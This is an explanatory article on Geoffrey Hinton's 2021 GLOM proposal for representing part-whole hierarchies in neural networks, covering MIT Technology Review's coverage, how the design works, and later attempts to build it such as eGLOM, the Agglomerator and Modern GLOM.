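# Geoffrey Hinton's 2021 GLOM proposal in MIT Technology Review, and Will Douglas Heaven's 2023 interviews with Hinton

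## What did MIT Technology Review report about GLOM in 2021, and who wrote it?

GLOM is a design for a computer vision system that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist in Toronto, published in February 2021. It is meant to let a neural network, the kind of computing system behind most of today's AI, see an image as people seem to, as objects with parts that have smaller parts of their own. Hinton had not built the system. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021), his 44-page paper, opens with the warning that it "does not describe a working system" and goes on to call GLOM imaginary. The name comes from the slang "glom together". About a week after the paper came out, Hinton told Aaron Brindle, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, that it might also stand for "Geoff's Last Original Model".

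*MIT Technology Review* ran a feature on Hinton's GLOM proposal on 16 April 2021, under the headline "Geoffrey Hinton has a hunch about what's next for AI". The writer was Siobhan Roberts, a science journalist, not Will Douglas Heaven, who covers AI for the magazine and interviewed Hinton in 2023, when Hinton left Google and began to warn about the technology. A blog post published the same day as Roberts's feature, *Whats Next in AI?* (2021), reprints its opening paragraphs and alerts readers to the length of Hinton's paper.

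### Hinton and neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called "neurons" although they only loosely resemble those in a brain, which act on one another through connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, determine what the network computes. A learning algorithm works through examples and adjusts the weights until the pixels of a cat photograph produce the label "cat", so nobody has to write rules for telling a cat from a dog. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019) explained the method in similar terms when it gave Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun its Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing.

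Hinton received the award late in a long argument over neural networks. Born in London in 1947, he took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and started graduate work on AI at Edinburgh in 1972. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a book about an early kind of neural network, which convinced most of the field that such devices were a dead end. Hinton recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that people thought he was "just completely crazy".

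In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that neural networks trained with backpropagation could learn their own internal representations of data, without anyone specifying what the middle layers should detect. Backpropagation measures the error at a network's output and passes it back towards the input, so that the weights in every layer can change to reduce it. For a long time the results stayed modest, because computers were slow and data scarce. By the early 2000s, according to ACM, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun belonged to a small group that remained committed to the approach.

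The ImageNet contest changed most minds. It challenged teams to build programs that could recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, and in its first two years no team reached 75% accuracy. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network and won by 10.8 percentage points, according to MIT Technology Review's November 2020 interview with Hinton. A year later nearly every team was using deep learning. By the time of the GLOM paper, Hinton worked at Google and advised the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto he had helped found. So Roberts was writing about one of the people most responsible for the field's dominant method, when Hinton was proposing something that method did not yet do.

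### Parts, wholes and parse trees

The feature focuses mainly on two ideas. One is the vector, a list of numbers. Three numbers fix the position of a point in space, and three more could give its colour. Inside a neural network, the activities of a group of units form a much longer list, which can encode a word, a nose or a whole scene. These vectors can be more or less similar to one another, a property Hinton strongly emphasises.

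The other idea is the part-whole hierarchy, which describes a scene as objects with parts and sub-parts. Roberts uses Hinton's face as the example. In a diagram called a parse tree, the face is at the top, and branches run down to the eyes, nose, ears and mouth. Linguists draw the same kind of tree to divide a sentence into phrases and then into words.

Hinton bases his view that people organise what they see in this way on mental imagery experiments from the 1970s. In one, people imagine a cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and point to the remaining corners. There are six, but Hinton reports that most people point to four, arranged in a square about halfway up, which is the layout of an octahedron. They know a cube's shape relative to a built-in top and bottom, and they can't use that knowledge when the task imposes a different axis. Hinton takes this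 as a sign that the mind assigns each object its own frame of reference and stores the positions of the parts relative to that frame. Such a description stays the same when the viewer moves, which would help explain how people recognise a familiar thing from an unfamiliar side.

This evidence is about people and does not show that a machine has to work the same way to see well. Hinton claims only that if we want networks to understand images as we do, we have to find out how they could represent such hierarchies. This is difficult because every image has a different tree, while a network's units and connections are fixed. An ordinary program can allocate new memory for each new nose, but a network cannot create new neurons. Hinton's earlier attempts to solve this problem, called capsules, had some success on small collections of images but did not scale well to larger ones.

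### How Roberts presents the idea

According to Roberts, GLOM began as a hunch in November 2020. Hinton calls it "my current best bet about how things fit together" and says his honest motive is curiosity. Roberts writes that the practical motive is to make AI more reliable and trustworthy. Hinton says GLOM is "vaporware" for now, a term for software that has been announced but that nobody can run.

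Roberts names two hard problems in computer vision that GLOM is supposed to address. The first is grouping parts into wholes. Parts are often ambiguous by themselves. A circle may be an eye or a wheel, and even if it is an eye, the circle alone doesn't show whether it is the left or the right one. The second problem is recognising an object from a new viewpoint.

Hinton explains the mechanism to Roberts by comparing it to a political echo chamber, where people listen mainly to those who already agree with them and their views converge. He says this is bad for a society but useful in a neural network, where image patches belonging to the same object could converge on one vector for it. The comparison appears in the paper too. Roberts also connects GLOM with intuition, which Hinton understands as the ability to see analogies effortlessly. If two things have similar vectors, a network can treat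 them alike without an explicit rule. Hinton had said much the same in *Communications of the ACM* two years before, arguing that brains evolved for perception and movement and are therefore better suited to analogy than to logic.

Hinton's conversation with Brindle makes it clearer what "trustworthy" might mean in practice. Hinton mentioned adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often in ways no person would notice, so that a network misidentifies them. In his view, they show that standard image-recognition networks are "doing it completely wrong", because the networks rely on fine textures that people cannot see. A system that recognised things by the relations among their parts should be harder to fool. Its mistakes might also be easier to follow, because an observer could see which parts of the image it had grouped together. Hinton thought this especially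 important for self-driving cars, and also suggested uses in satellite imagery, plant health and language. All of this depends, as he said, on somebody getting GLOM to work.

Hinton told Roberts he hoped that others would take up the idea and "turn philosophy into science". He returns to this distinction at the end of the paper, where he explains that the text began as a design document for a program but was taken over by the need to justify each design decision. He writes that leaving out the program made the ideas easier to explain and prevented a poor implementation from discrediting a good idea, but also created "serious credibility concerns". He argues that experiments separate science from philosophy because they can show that an extremely plausible idea is wrong or that a seemingly absurd one is right. His example of the latter is training an entire complicated system from end to end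 by making small corrections to its weights, which is how deep learning works. When the paper came out, he was already collaborating on a test of whether GLOM could recognise shapes from radically new viewpoints.

In the feature, Roberts describes a worry about vision systems that fail in strange ways, but does not discuss danger from machines more intelligent than people. Hinton did not make that danger a theme of his public remarks in *Communications of the ACM* in 2019 either. He raised concern there about the misuse of autonomous weapons.

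### What other researchers told Roberts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field's reliance on deep learning, liked the humility of the proposal and called it a corrective. He saw a founder of deep learning admitting that it had gaps and looking for something else. Hinton, however, told Brindle that some researchers believed deep learning was bad at symbolic structure, and said "I think they're wrong." He meant GLOM to show how a neural network could handle one piece of that structure. Marcus has a point, since Hinton concedes in the paper that earlier models, including his own, had not solved the problem. But Hinton's proposed remedy is another neural network, so it is hard to count GLOM as a move towards Marcus's side of the argument.

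Bengio, who had spent decades on neural networks, said that GLOM would be a feat if it worked, which suggests that the problem is hard. Chris Williams, a machine-learning researcher at Edinburgh, was more guarded and thought there was not yet enough evidence to judge the idea's significance.

Williams's verdict seems right for April 2021, and the history of neural networks supports it. For years theorists had argued that training would get stuck in poor solutions. Those solutions existed, but large networks rarely got trapped in them. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that what finally persuaded people "were not theorems; they were experimental results". A theoretical argument about neural networks had once been too pessimistic, and there was no reason to expect an optimistic one to be more reliable.

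Roberts also consulted Nick Frosst, who had worked with Hinton at Google, and Sue Becker, a former collaborator. Frosst described GLOM as typical of Hinton's research, in which Hinton finds a shortcut that people use to make sense of the world, builds it into a network, and tests whether the network gets better at vision.

Several of these commentators were close to the work. Frosst co-wrote two of the capsule papers that GLOM was meant to improve on. Becker published with Hinton in the early 1990s on networks that learn to find surfaces in images, and Williams wrote a paper with him in 1995. Hinton thanks Becker and Williams for helping him arrive at the ideas. The commentators were well placed to explain the problem, but as a sample of outside opinion they tend to be sympathetic, which makes Williams's reserve more significant.

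### Heaven's interview with Jeff Hawkins

Heaven's interview with Jeff Hawkins, *We'll never have true AI without first understanding the brain* (2021), covered a related theme and appeared on 3 March, about six weeks before Roberts's feature. The Brain Networks Laboratory (2021), a research group that chose the interview for a seminar, lists it under Heaven's byline.

Hawkins founded Palm Computing, which made the PalmPilot handheld computer, and later Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the part of the brain he holds responsible for intelligence. His book *A Thousand Brains* had come out the day before. He told Heaven that deep learning was useful and impressive but not intelligent, because it does not do what brains do. He said an intelligent system must meet at least four requirements. It has to learn by moving, even if only its eyes move, and keep learning without forgetting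 what it already knows. It has to store knowledge in reference frames, much as someone sliding a finger up the side of a coffee cup expects to reach the rim. It also needs something like the brain's cortical columns, tens of thousands of small circuits that each hold a partial picture of the world and agree on a common one through a kind of vote.

Heaven warned readers that not everyone was likely to agree. The engineering result Hawkins offered was a speed-up of up to fifty times in existing deep networks, which his team achieved by keeping most of the units silent at any moment, as the brain does. This gain in efficiency is little evidence of whether the four requirements are the right ones. Hawkins was cheerful about where it would all lead, saying "Some bad, but mostly good."

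GLOM has columns too, one for each small patch of the image, and neighbouring columns influence one another until their interpretations of the image agree. Contributors to *Geoff Hinton and the Thousand Brains Theory*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, noticed the likeness at once, and one of them pointed out that Hinton, unlike Numenta, is explicitly seeking a parse tree. Hinton also sets aside movement, which comes first on Hawkins's list, to deal with a single glance. A footnote in Hinton's paper attributes to "Jeff Hawkins and others" the belief that the brain learns by predicting what comes next, but it does not discuss columns or voting.

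## How would GLOM represent an image as parts and wholes?

Hinton needed a way to use the same units to represent a different parse tree for each image. A network can't reassign its units for each one, because what a unit stands for depends on its weights, which change slowly during training.

### Capsules and why Hinton gave them up

Hinton's earlier models reserved groups of units, called capsules, in advance. Each capsule was dedicated to one type of part in one region of the image. There might be one capsule for mouths in the lower left and another for wheels in the same place. The activities inside the mouth capsule would describe that mouth's position, tilt and other properties. Any one image would activate only a few capsules, and connecting those would give the parse tree.

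Routing means working out which part belongs to which whole. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton give a procedure for it in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). Each part capsule makes a prediction about every whole it might belong to. A nose capsule, for example, starts by dividing its influence equally among the candidate wholes. Each candidate then combines the predictions it receives, and the nose capsule shifts its influence toward the candidates whose combined result agrees with its own prediction. After a few rounds, most of its influence should go to a single face.

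Hinton came to think that the fundamental weakness of capsules was their fixed list of part types. A person or a learning algorithm has to decide whether an eye and a car headlight are different types of part. If one capsule covers both, it can't predict whether the whole is a face or a car. If each has its own capsule, the network can't use the similarity between how a pair of eyes sits in a face and how a pair of headlights sits in a car. Capsules had also scaled poorly. In a National Science Foundation CISE Distinguished Lecture shortly before the paper came out, Hinton told the audience to think of them as "a transformer that doesn't work very well".

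In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 variants of the 2017 design and checked whether the routing changed from image to image. It hardly did in one five-layer version, which they trained on distorted handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy. Capsules in two of the middle layers effectively had fewer than two destinations each, and only about six of the sixteen capsules in the fourth layer were still active. Because the tree stayed nearly the same for every picture, it wasn't parsing each one into parts and wholes. The network had learned to classify digits without building the hierarchy it was designed to build, so good accuracy alone is weak evidence that a network represents parts and wholes.

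### Locations, levels and two kinds of prediction

GLOM assigns units to locations in the image rather than to types of part. It divides the image into a grid, and each location has a column of about five levels with one vector at each level. For a patch in the middle of somebody's pupil, the five vectors might represent the pupil, the eye, the face, the person and the scene. If that location showed a car's headlight instead, the units that had held the eye vector would hold a headlight vector. The two vectors can be similar in some respects and different in others, so nobody has to decide whether eyes and headlights are one type of part or two. GLOM also doesn't need routing, because each location has only one vector at the face level and so can't represent two faces at once.

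Five levels are too few to cover the range from stars to atomic nuclei. Hinton supposes that people handle such a range by remapping the levels. To see the detail of an iris, they would treat the face as the whole scene and use the levels again from there.

Neural networks connect each level with the next. A bottom-up network takes the vector for a part, such as a nose, and predicts the vector for the whole it would belong to, such as a face, including the face's position and orientation. A top-down network predicts the part's vector from the whole's. The networks have the same weights in every column.

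GLOM is meant to hold the same face vector at every location on a face, which makes top-down prediction difficult because that one vector must yield a nose in one place and a mouth in another. Hinton's solution is to give the network the coordinates of the location too. He illustrates this with a row of pixels whose brightness rises steadily according to brightness = ax + b, where x is the position. All the pixels can store the same pair of numbers, a and b. If a is 2 and b is 10, a decoder that receives the pair and the position 1 returns 12, and at position 4 it returns 18. Similarly, the top-down network can use the face vector and the coordinates to compute where on the face the location is, and so which part belongs there.

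### How the vectors change

GLOM treats a still picture as a film in which every frame is the same, which gives the vectors time to settle. At each time step, the new vector at a given level and location is a weighted average of four contributions:

1. the bottom-up prediction from the level below
2. the top-down prediction from the level above
3. the vector's own previous value
4. an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby locations, with more weight on the similar ones.

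The balance between the sources should shift over time, because the bottom-up prediction is the most reliable when a picture first appears and the others improve as the rest of the image takes shape.

The fourth contribution is attention, and it produces the echo chambers of Hinton's comparison. The weight that location x gives to location y is

w_xy = exp(β L_x · L_y) / Σ_z exp(β L_x · L_z)

Here L_x and L_y are the vectors at level L for the two locations. The dot stands for the scalar product, which is calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way. The exponential function, exp, exaggerates the differences between these products, and a higher β exaggerates them more. When β is high, only the closest matches get much weight. Dividing by the sum over every location z that x attends to makes the weights add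 up to 1.

In this example, three locations, A, B and C, have vectors of length 1 in a plane, pointing at 0°, 20° and 90°. β is 5, and each location attends to all three, including itself. A's scalar products are 1 with itself, 0.940 with B and 0 with C. Multiplying these by 5 and taking exponentials gives 148.4, 109.8 and 1. Dividing each result by their total gives the weights in the first row.

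| Location | Direction before | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.573 | 0.424 | 0.004 | 8.7° |
| B | 20° | 0.416 | 0.563 | 0.021 | 12.7° |
| C | 90° | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.958 | 87.6° |

One round of averaging shrinks the gap between A and B from 20° to 4° but barely moves C. A and B are starting to form an island that doesn't include C.

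If the vectors are only averaged, and nothing resets them to length 1, C eventually joins the other two. It reaches about 69° after four rounds and 45° after five, and by the seventh all three vectors point at about 20°. Mathematicians have proved similar results for closely related rules. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes a simplified form of attention in which every vector keeps length 1 and attends to all the others. From almost any starting arrangement, the vectors end up identical, but they can first spend a very long time in several separate clusters, and that time grows exponentially with β. Hinton's suggestion of raising β as GLOM settles therefore looks sensible, since it would help islands last as long as the system needs them.

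Keeping part of the old vector does not prevent the merger. Alcalde, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2025), in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe*, study a rule that mixes each vector's previous value with its attention average, which amounts to the third and fourth items on GLOM's list. If the steps are small enough, all the vectors still converge on one point. The two predictions from the levels above and below can keep islands apart. A patch that shows part of a wheel keeps producing a bottom-up prediction of a bicycle, however many of its neighbours have settled on a face, and that prediction enters the average at every step. Hinton gives no proof that the predictions will balance the pull of attention correctly, and whether they do depends on what the networks have learned.

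Ordinary language models offer some encouragement, because their learned weights also interfere with the merging. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the vectors in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, synchronise if its weights are random, but in the trained model a measure of their agreement stays near 0.8 through all twelve layers. GPT-2 has many components that GLOM lacks, so the comparison only shows that repeated attention need not make the vectors uniform.

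### Islands as a parse tree

Once the vectors have settled, they represent the tree of parts and wholes. At a low level, all the locations on the nose share one vector, forming an island, and all those on the mouth share another. One level up, the nose and mouth locations share a single face vector with the cheeks and eyes. GLOM represents the nose and mouth as parts of the face by having the face island cover their islands. Higher levels should have larger islands. An island can also be in separate pieces. Hinton's example is the sentence "Will this slow phrase structure grammarians down?", in which "slow" and "down" belong together although other words separate them. In a picture, an animal standing behind a tree trunk would be split in the same way.

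The shared vector describes the whole, not a blend of what is visible at each location. Suppose some parts of an object are pale green and others are mauve. At the part level, each location has one colour or the other. At the object level, Hinton proposes that every location has the same compound colour, something like "pale-green-and-mauve". The same goes for shape.

GLOM would group a nose and a mouth into a face by comparing the face each one predicts, rather than by matching the two features directly. From the nose vector, the bottom-up network predicts a face with a certain position, size and orientation, and it makes another prediction from the mouth vector. If the two features belong to one face, the predictions nearly coincide, attention makes them more alike, and the resulting face vector gives top-down support to both features. If the features belong to different faces, the predictions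 would differ in position or angle, and the attention weights between them would be small. Because the vectors have many dimensions, a close match is unlikely to happen by chance.

This arrangement also handles ambiguous parts better than one of Hinton's capsule models did. In that model, a part's predictions about the whole were fixed, and routing could only change how much they counted, so the model had to decide early whether an ambiguous circle was a left or a right eye. In GLOM, the circle's prediction can start out vague and become sharper as the rest of the face emerges.

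Hinton hopes the same predictions will let GLOM handle new viewpoints. When someone turns their head, the positions of the nose and face in the image change, but the nose stays in the same place on the face. GLOM's weights are supposed to capture that constant relation, while the vectors carry the changing positions. Locations interact only by averaging, which pushes the networks to learn the relation. If the bottom-up network doesn't convert each part's position into the correct position for the whole, the predictions won't match and no island will form. Hinton expects that GLOM could treat an unfamiliar object as a mixture of familiar kinds whose appearance from other angles it has already learned.

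Hinton admits that much of this argument also applies to convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition networks of the time, which scan a picture with the same small filters at every position. They learn about viewpoint mainly from large numbers of examples. He had developed capsules partly because of three supposed faults in these networks, but by 2021 he had softened on two. He had complained that they throw away the exact positions of parts as they pool information over larger regions, which he now calls a misunderstanding. He had also complained that they don't represent the relation between part and whole, but he now writes that "appearances can be deceptive", since they may have learned to do something of the kind. He still objects that their units compare activities only with fixed weights, and not with other activities as attention does. The case for GLOM over a convolutional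 network was therefore much less clear than his remarks to Brindle suggested, and settling it would require an experiment on unfamiliar viewpoints.

### Training, and the danger of collapse

Hinton would train GLOM to restore regions removed from an image. Backpropagation would carry the error back through all the time steps and adjust the bottom-up and top-down networks. If the missing regions are large, recognising what is in the picture should help, because a network that has identified a face can better predict what belongs in the gap below the nose. BERT, a Google language model, learned in much the same way from sentences with missing words.

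But Hinton notes in the slides for his National Science Foundation lecture that filling gaps won't produce islands by itself. He therefore adds a second training goal, which is to move the bottom-up and top-down predictions towards the consensus vector, the weighted average of the four contributions after each update. The consensus draws on more information than either network has alone, so both can learn from it. As they get better at predicting it, neighbouring locations on the same object should agree more.

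Rewarding agreement is risky because the easiest way to agree is to make every vector the same. Hinton describes a version of this collapse in which all the vectors shrink almost to zero, so they hardly differ, and the part of the network that rebuilds the image compensates with enormous weights. Contrastive learning, the usual protection, rewards similar vectors for things that belong together and pushes apart the vectors of things that don't. Researchers had applied it with great success to crops of photographs, training networks to give similar vectors to two crops only if they came from the same photograph. Hinton finds this unsuitable for recognising objects. If one crop shows a dog and a ball and another crop of the same photograph shows the ball and a child, there is no reason for their vectors to match at the object level.

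GLOM would match each location only with selected others, and Hinton thinks this selectivity might remove most of the pressure to collapse. Two arbitrary crops can never agree completely, so the training error keeps pushing their vectors together. But locations on one object can form an island of almost perfect agreement, leaving little error. He writes that this, together with the task of restoring the image and other recent training techniques, may make contrasting examples unnecessary.

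The argument has a gap, because a single island covering the whole picture would also satisfy the demand for agreement. The restoration task rules this out only for levels whose information it needs. The lower levels might fill in most of the missing regions while the upper ones became uniform. Modi and Rawat (2026) report roughly this problem in *Modern GLOM*, where they say their earlier GLOM-like system collapsed when they tried to represent several levels of the hierarchy.

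### GLOM as an unusual transformer

Hinton presents GLOM as a simplified and rearranged version of the transformer, which was already the dominant design for language when he wrote. A transformer holds a vector for each word or image patch and refines it through a series of layers. In his lecture for the National Science Foundation, Hinton gave the example of the word "may", which without its capital letter could be a month, a verb or a woman's name. Other words in the sentence help show which it is, and attention determines how much each of them counts.

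A transformer computes three vectors from each word's vector, using a separate set of learned weights for each. The query describes the kind of information that would be useful for interpreting the word, the key describes the kind of information the word can provide, and the value is the information passed on. When the query from "may" closely matches a neighbouring word's key, that neighbour's value has a large effect on the new vector for "may". GLOM has no such weights and uses the same unaltered vector as query, key and value, which is why its attention can only make similar vectors more alike.

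Hinton defends the simplification with the example of a mouth. In an ordinary transformer, a possible mouth could gain support from a nose if the mouth's query specified a nose in the right position and the nose's value then made the mouth vector more mouth-like. Support from an eye would need a different query. Transformers can do this because they run several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, but using one head for every pair of parts seems clumsy to Hinton. If all the parts predict a face instead, a single comparison at the face level covers every pair.

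GLOM turns a transformer's attention heads into levels of the part-whole hierarchy, each of which exchanges information only with the levels directly above and below. A standard transformer learns new weights for each layer, but GLOM uses the same weights throughout because its layers are successive time steps of one network. This makes GLOM a good deal less flexible, but it gives GLOM a structure that people can inspect, even if nobody can say what the individual numbers in a vector mean.

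### What it would cost

A face that covers a thousand locations would have a thousand copies of its vector. Hinton argues that this duplication, though it looks wasteful, is useful before the system has settled which locations belong together. A location on the border between two objects can hold a mixture of both object vectors until the evidence favours one. This works because unrelated vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. The average of two such vectors of equal length is only about 45° from each of them and close to 90° from almost all others. Copies also reduce the computation needed for long-range interactions, since the system can sample one location in a distant island to find out what the whole island represents.

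The bottom-up and top-down networks also have to run at every location. On a computer this is fairly efficient, because the machine can fetch a weight from memory once and use it many times. A brain would need a separate set of connections for each location, and would have to learn the same facts about noses separately in each one. Hinton argues that biology can tolerate this waste, since a brain cell also carries the instructions for being a liver cell. He considers the repeated learning a more serious problem, and suggests that columns could share knowledge through distillation, by learning to match one another's outputs.

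Some of GLOM's limits come from simplifications in the paper. Hinton assumes an eye or camera that sees equally sharply everywhere. Each location can hold only one object at a time, so the system would have to switch between two scenes to see both the goods in a shop window and the street reflected in the glass. Hinton also says that much work remains on the boundaries between objects, which ought to affect which locations attend to each other. Because the vectors need several steps to settle, GLOM could not make out a complicated shape that was changing quickly. He thinks people have the same trouble, and suggests testing this by throwing a lumpy potato into the air so that it spins once or twice a second and trying to see its shape.

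Another biological doubt is that, if GLOM needed contrasting examples, a brain would have to process them without interrupting what it was seeing. Hinton speculates that this might happen during sleep. He mentions preliminary experiments with handwritten digits in which long training on agreement alone gradually damaged performance, and a little contrastive training quickly restored it. Those experiments tested the learning method, not GLOM, and provide no direct evidence about sleep. Backpropagation is a harder problem, because it is difficult to see how a brain could send errors back through a whole series of time steps. The consensus vector might provide a teaching signal at each level without doing that, but the networks between the levels also have inner layers, and Hinton left the question of how a brain would train those to another paper.

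## Has GLOM worked when people built it?

Simplified versions of GLOM have worked on simplified problems, but nobody seems to have shown with measurements that the full design can find parts and wholes in ordinary photographs.

### Faces and sheep made of ellipses

In November 2022, Culp, Sabour and Hinton published *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, the test Hinton was already working on when his GLOM paper appeared. They built a reduced version, eGLOM, to see how it handled parts that mean little by themselves. An ellipse could be an eye, a nose or a piece of a sheep, so its vector has to predict several possible wholes at once, and attention has to pick out the one that the other ellipses also predict.

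Every object in the test consisted of five ellipses. Some images contained faces and sheep. Others contained twenty types of object that the researchers had generated at random, to check that eGLOM's results didn't depend on some peculiarity of faces or sheep. Instead of pixels, eGLOM received six numbers for each ellipse, giving its position, rotation and size. It ran a column only at the centre of each ellipse, and each column had two levels, one for the ellipse and one for the whole object. The researchers trained eGLOM on 500,000 examples labelled with each object's type and pose (its position, orientation and scale).

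For comparison, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to rebuild the input from the compressed version. This one also had to predict the whole object. They made its task easier by always listing the parts in the same order, with the nose first for a face. eGLOM does not use the order of the parts.

When each image contained one object, drawn from twenty types, eGLOM's mean squared error on the whole object was 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, against 1.0 × 10⁻² for the autoencoder. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 0.005 for eGLOM and 0.1 for the autoencoder, when an object's position could vary over a range of 1.5. eGLOM had 2.0 million parameters, against the autoencoder's 5.4 million.

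This comparison is a weak test of attention, because all five ellipses belong to the same object, so there is nothing to separate. Culp and colleagues used single objects here because the autoencoder did so badly on images with two. Images with two objects are the better test of whether islands form. eGLOM failed on them without attention, but with attention it could separate the objects even when they overlapped heavily. It needed at least five rounds of updating. Further rounds could increase the error, perhaps because eGLOM could change the numbers describing each ellipse, and they drifted from their correct values.

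In another test, the researchers moved and resized one or two ellipses so that they no longer quite fitted the object. The error on the whole object rose to 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ on two-object images, about ten times the figure for undistorted pairs of faces and sheep, but still far below the autoencoder's error on a single undistorted object. eGLOM also moved the distorted ellipses back towards their true shapes, which it could do because the top-down prediction has all the weight at the ellipse level by the last round.

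The results on unfamiliar rotations were weaker. Culp and colleagues divided the circle into quarters, trained eGLOM on two opposite quarters and tested it on the other two, so no test angle was more than 45° from one it had seen. Its performance fell as the angles moved away from the training range, though it could still identify the objects to some extent, unlike the autoencoder. But Hinton had hoped that GLOM would cope with radically new viewpoints, and rotating a flat drawing is one of the mildest changes of viewpoint. If the bottom-up network had fully learned the constant relation between a part and its whole, the new angles should have barely reduced eGLOM's performance.

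The researchers acknowledge that eGLOM needed labels, didn't work from pixels and hadn't yet been compared with a transformer. The lack of pixels matters a great deal because the six numbers give eGLOM the pose of every part, which a system working from a photograph would have to infer. Without a transformer baseline, it's hard to say whether GLOM's structure was responsible for the success, since a transformer can also combine evidence from several ellipses. eGLOM also had only two levels, so it didn't test whether a taller hierarchy would work.

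### The Agglomerator

Garau, Bisagno and colleagues at the University of Trento had already applied GLOM's design to real pixels. Their 2022 paper, *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, presented the Agglomerator, which keeps most of GLOM's architecture, including the columns, the networks between levels and the attention. For 32 × 32-pixel images, it used 64 columns, usually with three levels, and six rounds of updating.

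The training followed Hinton's design less closely, because the Agglomerator learned from labels rather than by restoring missing regions. The researchers first used contrastive learning, with labels to determine which images belonged together. They then fixed those weights and trained a classifier on top.

The Agglomerator misclassified 0.01% of the images in SmallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys, and 0.30% of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 11.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 40.97% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The 2017 capsule design had error rates of 10.6% and 82% on those two sets, so the Agglomerator did about as well with ten classes and much better with a hundred. This fits Hinton's view that capsules scaled badly, although differences in training may account for some of the improvement. A large vision transformer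 had error rates of only 0.85% and 6.75%, but it had nearly nine times as many parameters as the Agglomerator and had first learned from a much larger set of images.

These figures measure classification, which didn't depend on attention, the mechanism that is supposed to form islands. When Garau and colleagues removed attention, the error on CIFAR-10 after 100 passes through the training images was 12.7%, compared with 12.8% for the complete system. They say islands still need attention to emerge, and their pictures of a few samples look like what Hinton described. In a photograph of an aeroplane, small islands at the middle levels give way to two at the top, one for the plane and one for the background. But they did not measure how often the islands matched real parts. Good accuracy doesn't show that the system parses images into parts, since capsule networks had also classified digits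 without parsing them.

### Asynchronous Perception Machines

*Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training* (Modi and Rawat, 2024) keeps much less of GLOM. Its system, APM, compresses the image into one vector, copies that vector to every location and adds the location's coordinates. A single network then computes what belongs at each location. This is close to Hinton's idea that one face vector plus a position could yield a nose or a mouth. But APM's columns don't communicate, so it has no attention between columns and no process for bringing them into agreement. APM also leaves out GLOM's separate levels and the networks that run up and down between them.

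APM was designed for test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights to each new image before classifying it. A larger pretrained model, the teacher, processes the image once and produces a summary vector. APM starts with random weights and trains for about 20 rounds to reproduce that vector from the image. The teacher was usually CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match photographs with captions.

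On ImageNet, APM reached 68.1% accuracy, slightly above the 66.7% of its teacher, a version of CLIP. But CLIP alone scored 68.3% when the researchers combined several wordings of each label. The gain was larger on images with heavy blur, noise and other corruption, where APM with a larger teacher averaged 50.3%, compared with 42.1% for that teacher. APM also needed about half as much computation as running CLIP for the same number of rounds.

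This is useful engineering, but it provides little evidence about whether GLOM can build a parse tree. The evidence for islands comes from plots in which the vectors for one image form clusters over 250 rounds of training. APM also learned from CLIP's summary, so it is hard to tell how much of the grouping came from CLIP.

### Modern GLOM

Two years later, the same researchers, Modi and Rawat, wrote in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (2026) that an implementation of GLOM "has continued to remain elusive for our community". APM's internal vectors collapsed even when they trained it on ordinary image classification. Averaging the vectors still gave usable classifications, but attempts to label every part of an image "were met with utter failure". They also tried contrastive learning on local patches and restoring masked regions, but both were too slow. Restoring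 missing regions was the main training task in Hinton's proposal, so its slowness here is some evidence against his training method, though APM lacked much of his architecture.

Modi and Rawat's new version brings back the bottom-up and top-down networks, and it limits attention to a neighbourhood that grows at higher levels. They argue that averaging over every location pulls all the vectors towards a single mean, as mathematicians have proved happens in simpler forms of attention. They also want a fixed angle between the vector for a part and the vector for its whole, which they call a canonical lock, because the higher level would add no information if the two vectors were identical.

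To test the idea, they defined a five-level hierarchy of labels for a collection of celebrity portraits. The lowest level has eleven classes, including the left eyebrow, the nose and the upper lip. The two eyebrows merge at the second level, the eyebrows and eyes become the upper face at the third, and only the face and background remain at the fifth. The system has a separate classifier for each level, trained on these labels.

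Modi and Rawat say the new system can learn from a single training image and generalise with competitive accuracy, but they leave their quantitative results to a later paper. The only accuracy figures they give for the hierarchy come from one sample face:

| Level | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 11 | 91.9% |
| 2 | 7 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 96.9% |
| 5 (coarsest) | 2 | 98.2% |

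It is odd that the second figure is lower than the first. Each class at level 2 is either a level 1 class or a combination of several, so a lookup table could convert the level 1 answers into level 2 answers without losing accuracy. If the figures are shares of pixels, at least 1.9% of the pixels in this face have the right part and the wrong whole. The bottom-up and top-down networks are supposed to make the levels consistent with one another, but here the levels were not fully consistent.

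The hierarchy is also the same for every face. The labels already specify that a nose is part of a face, so the system only has to find where the nose is. Testing with a fixed set of face labels therefore can't show whether a network can represent a different hierarchy for each image.

### Do ordinary vision models group parts anyway?

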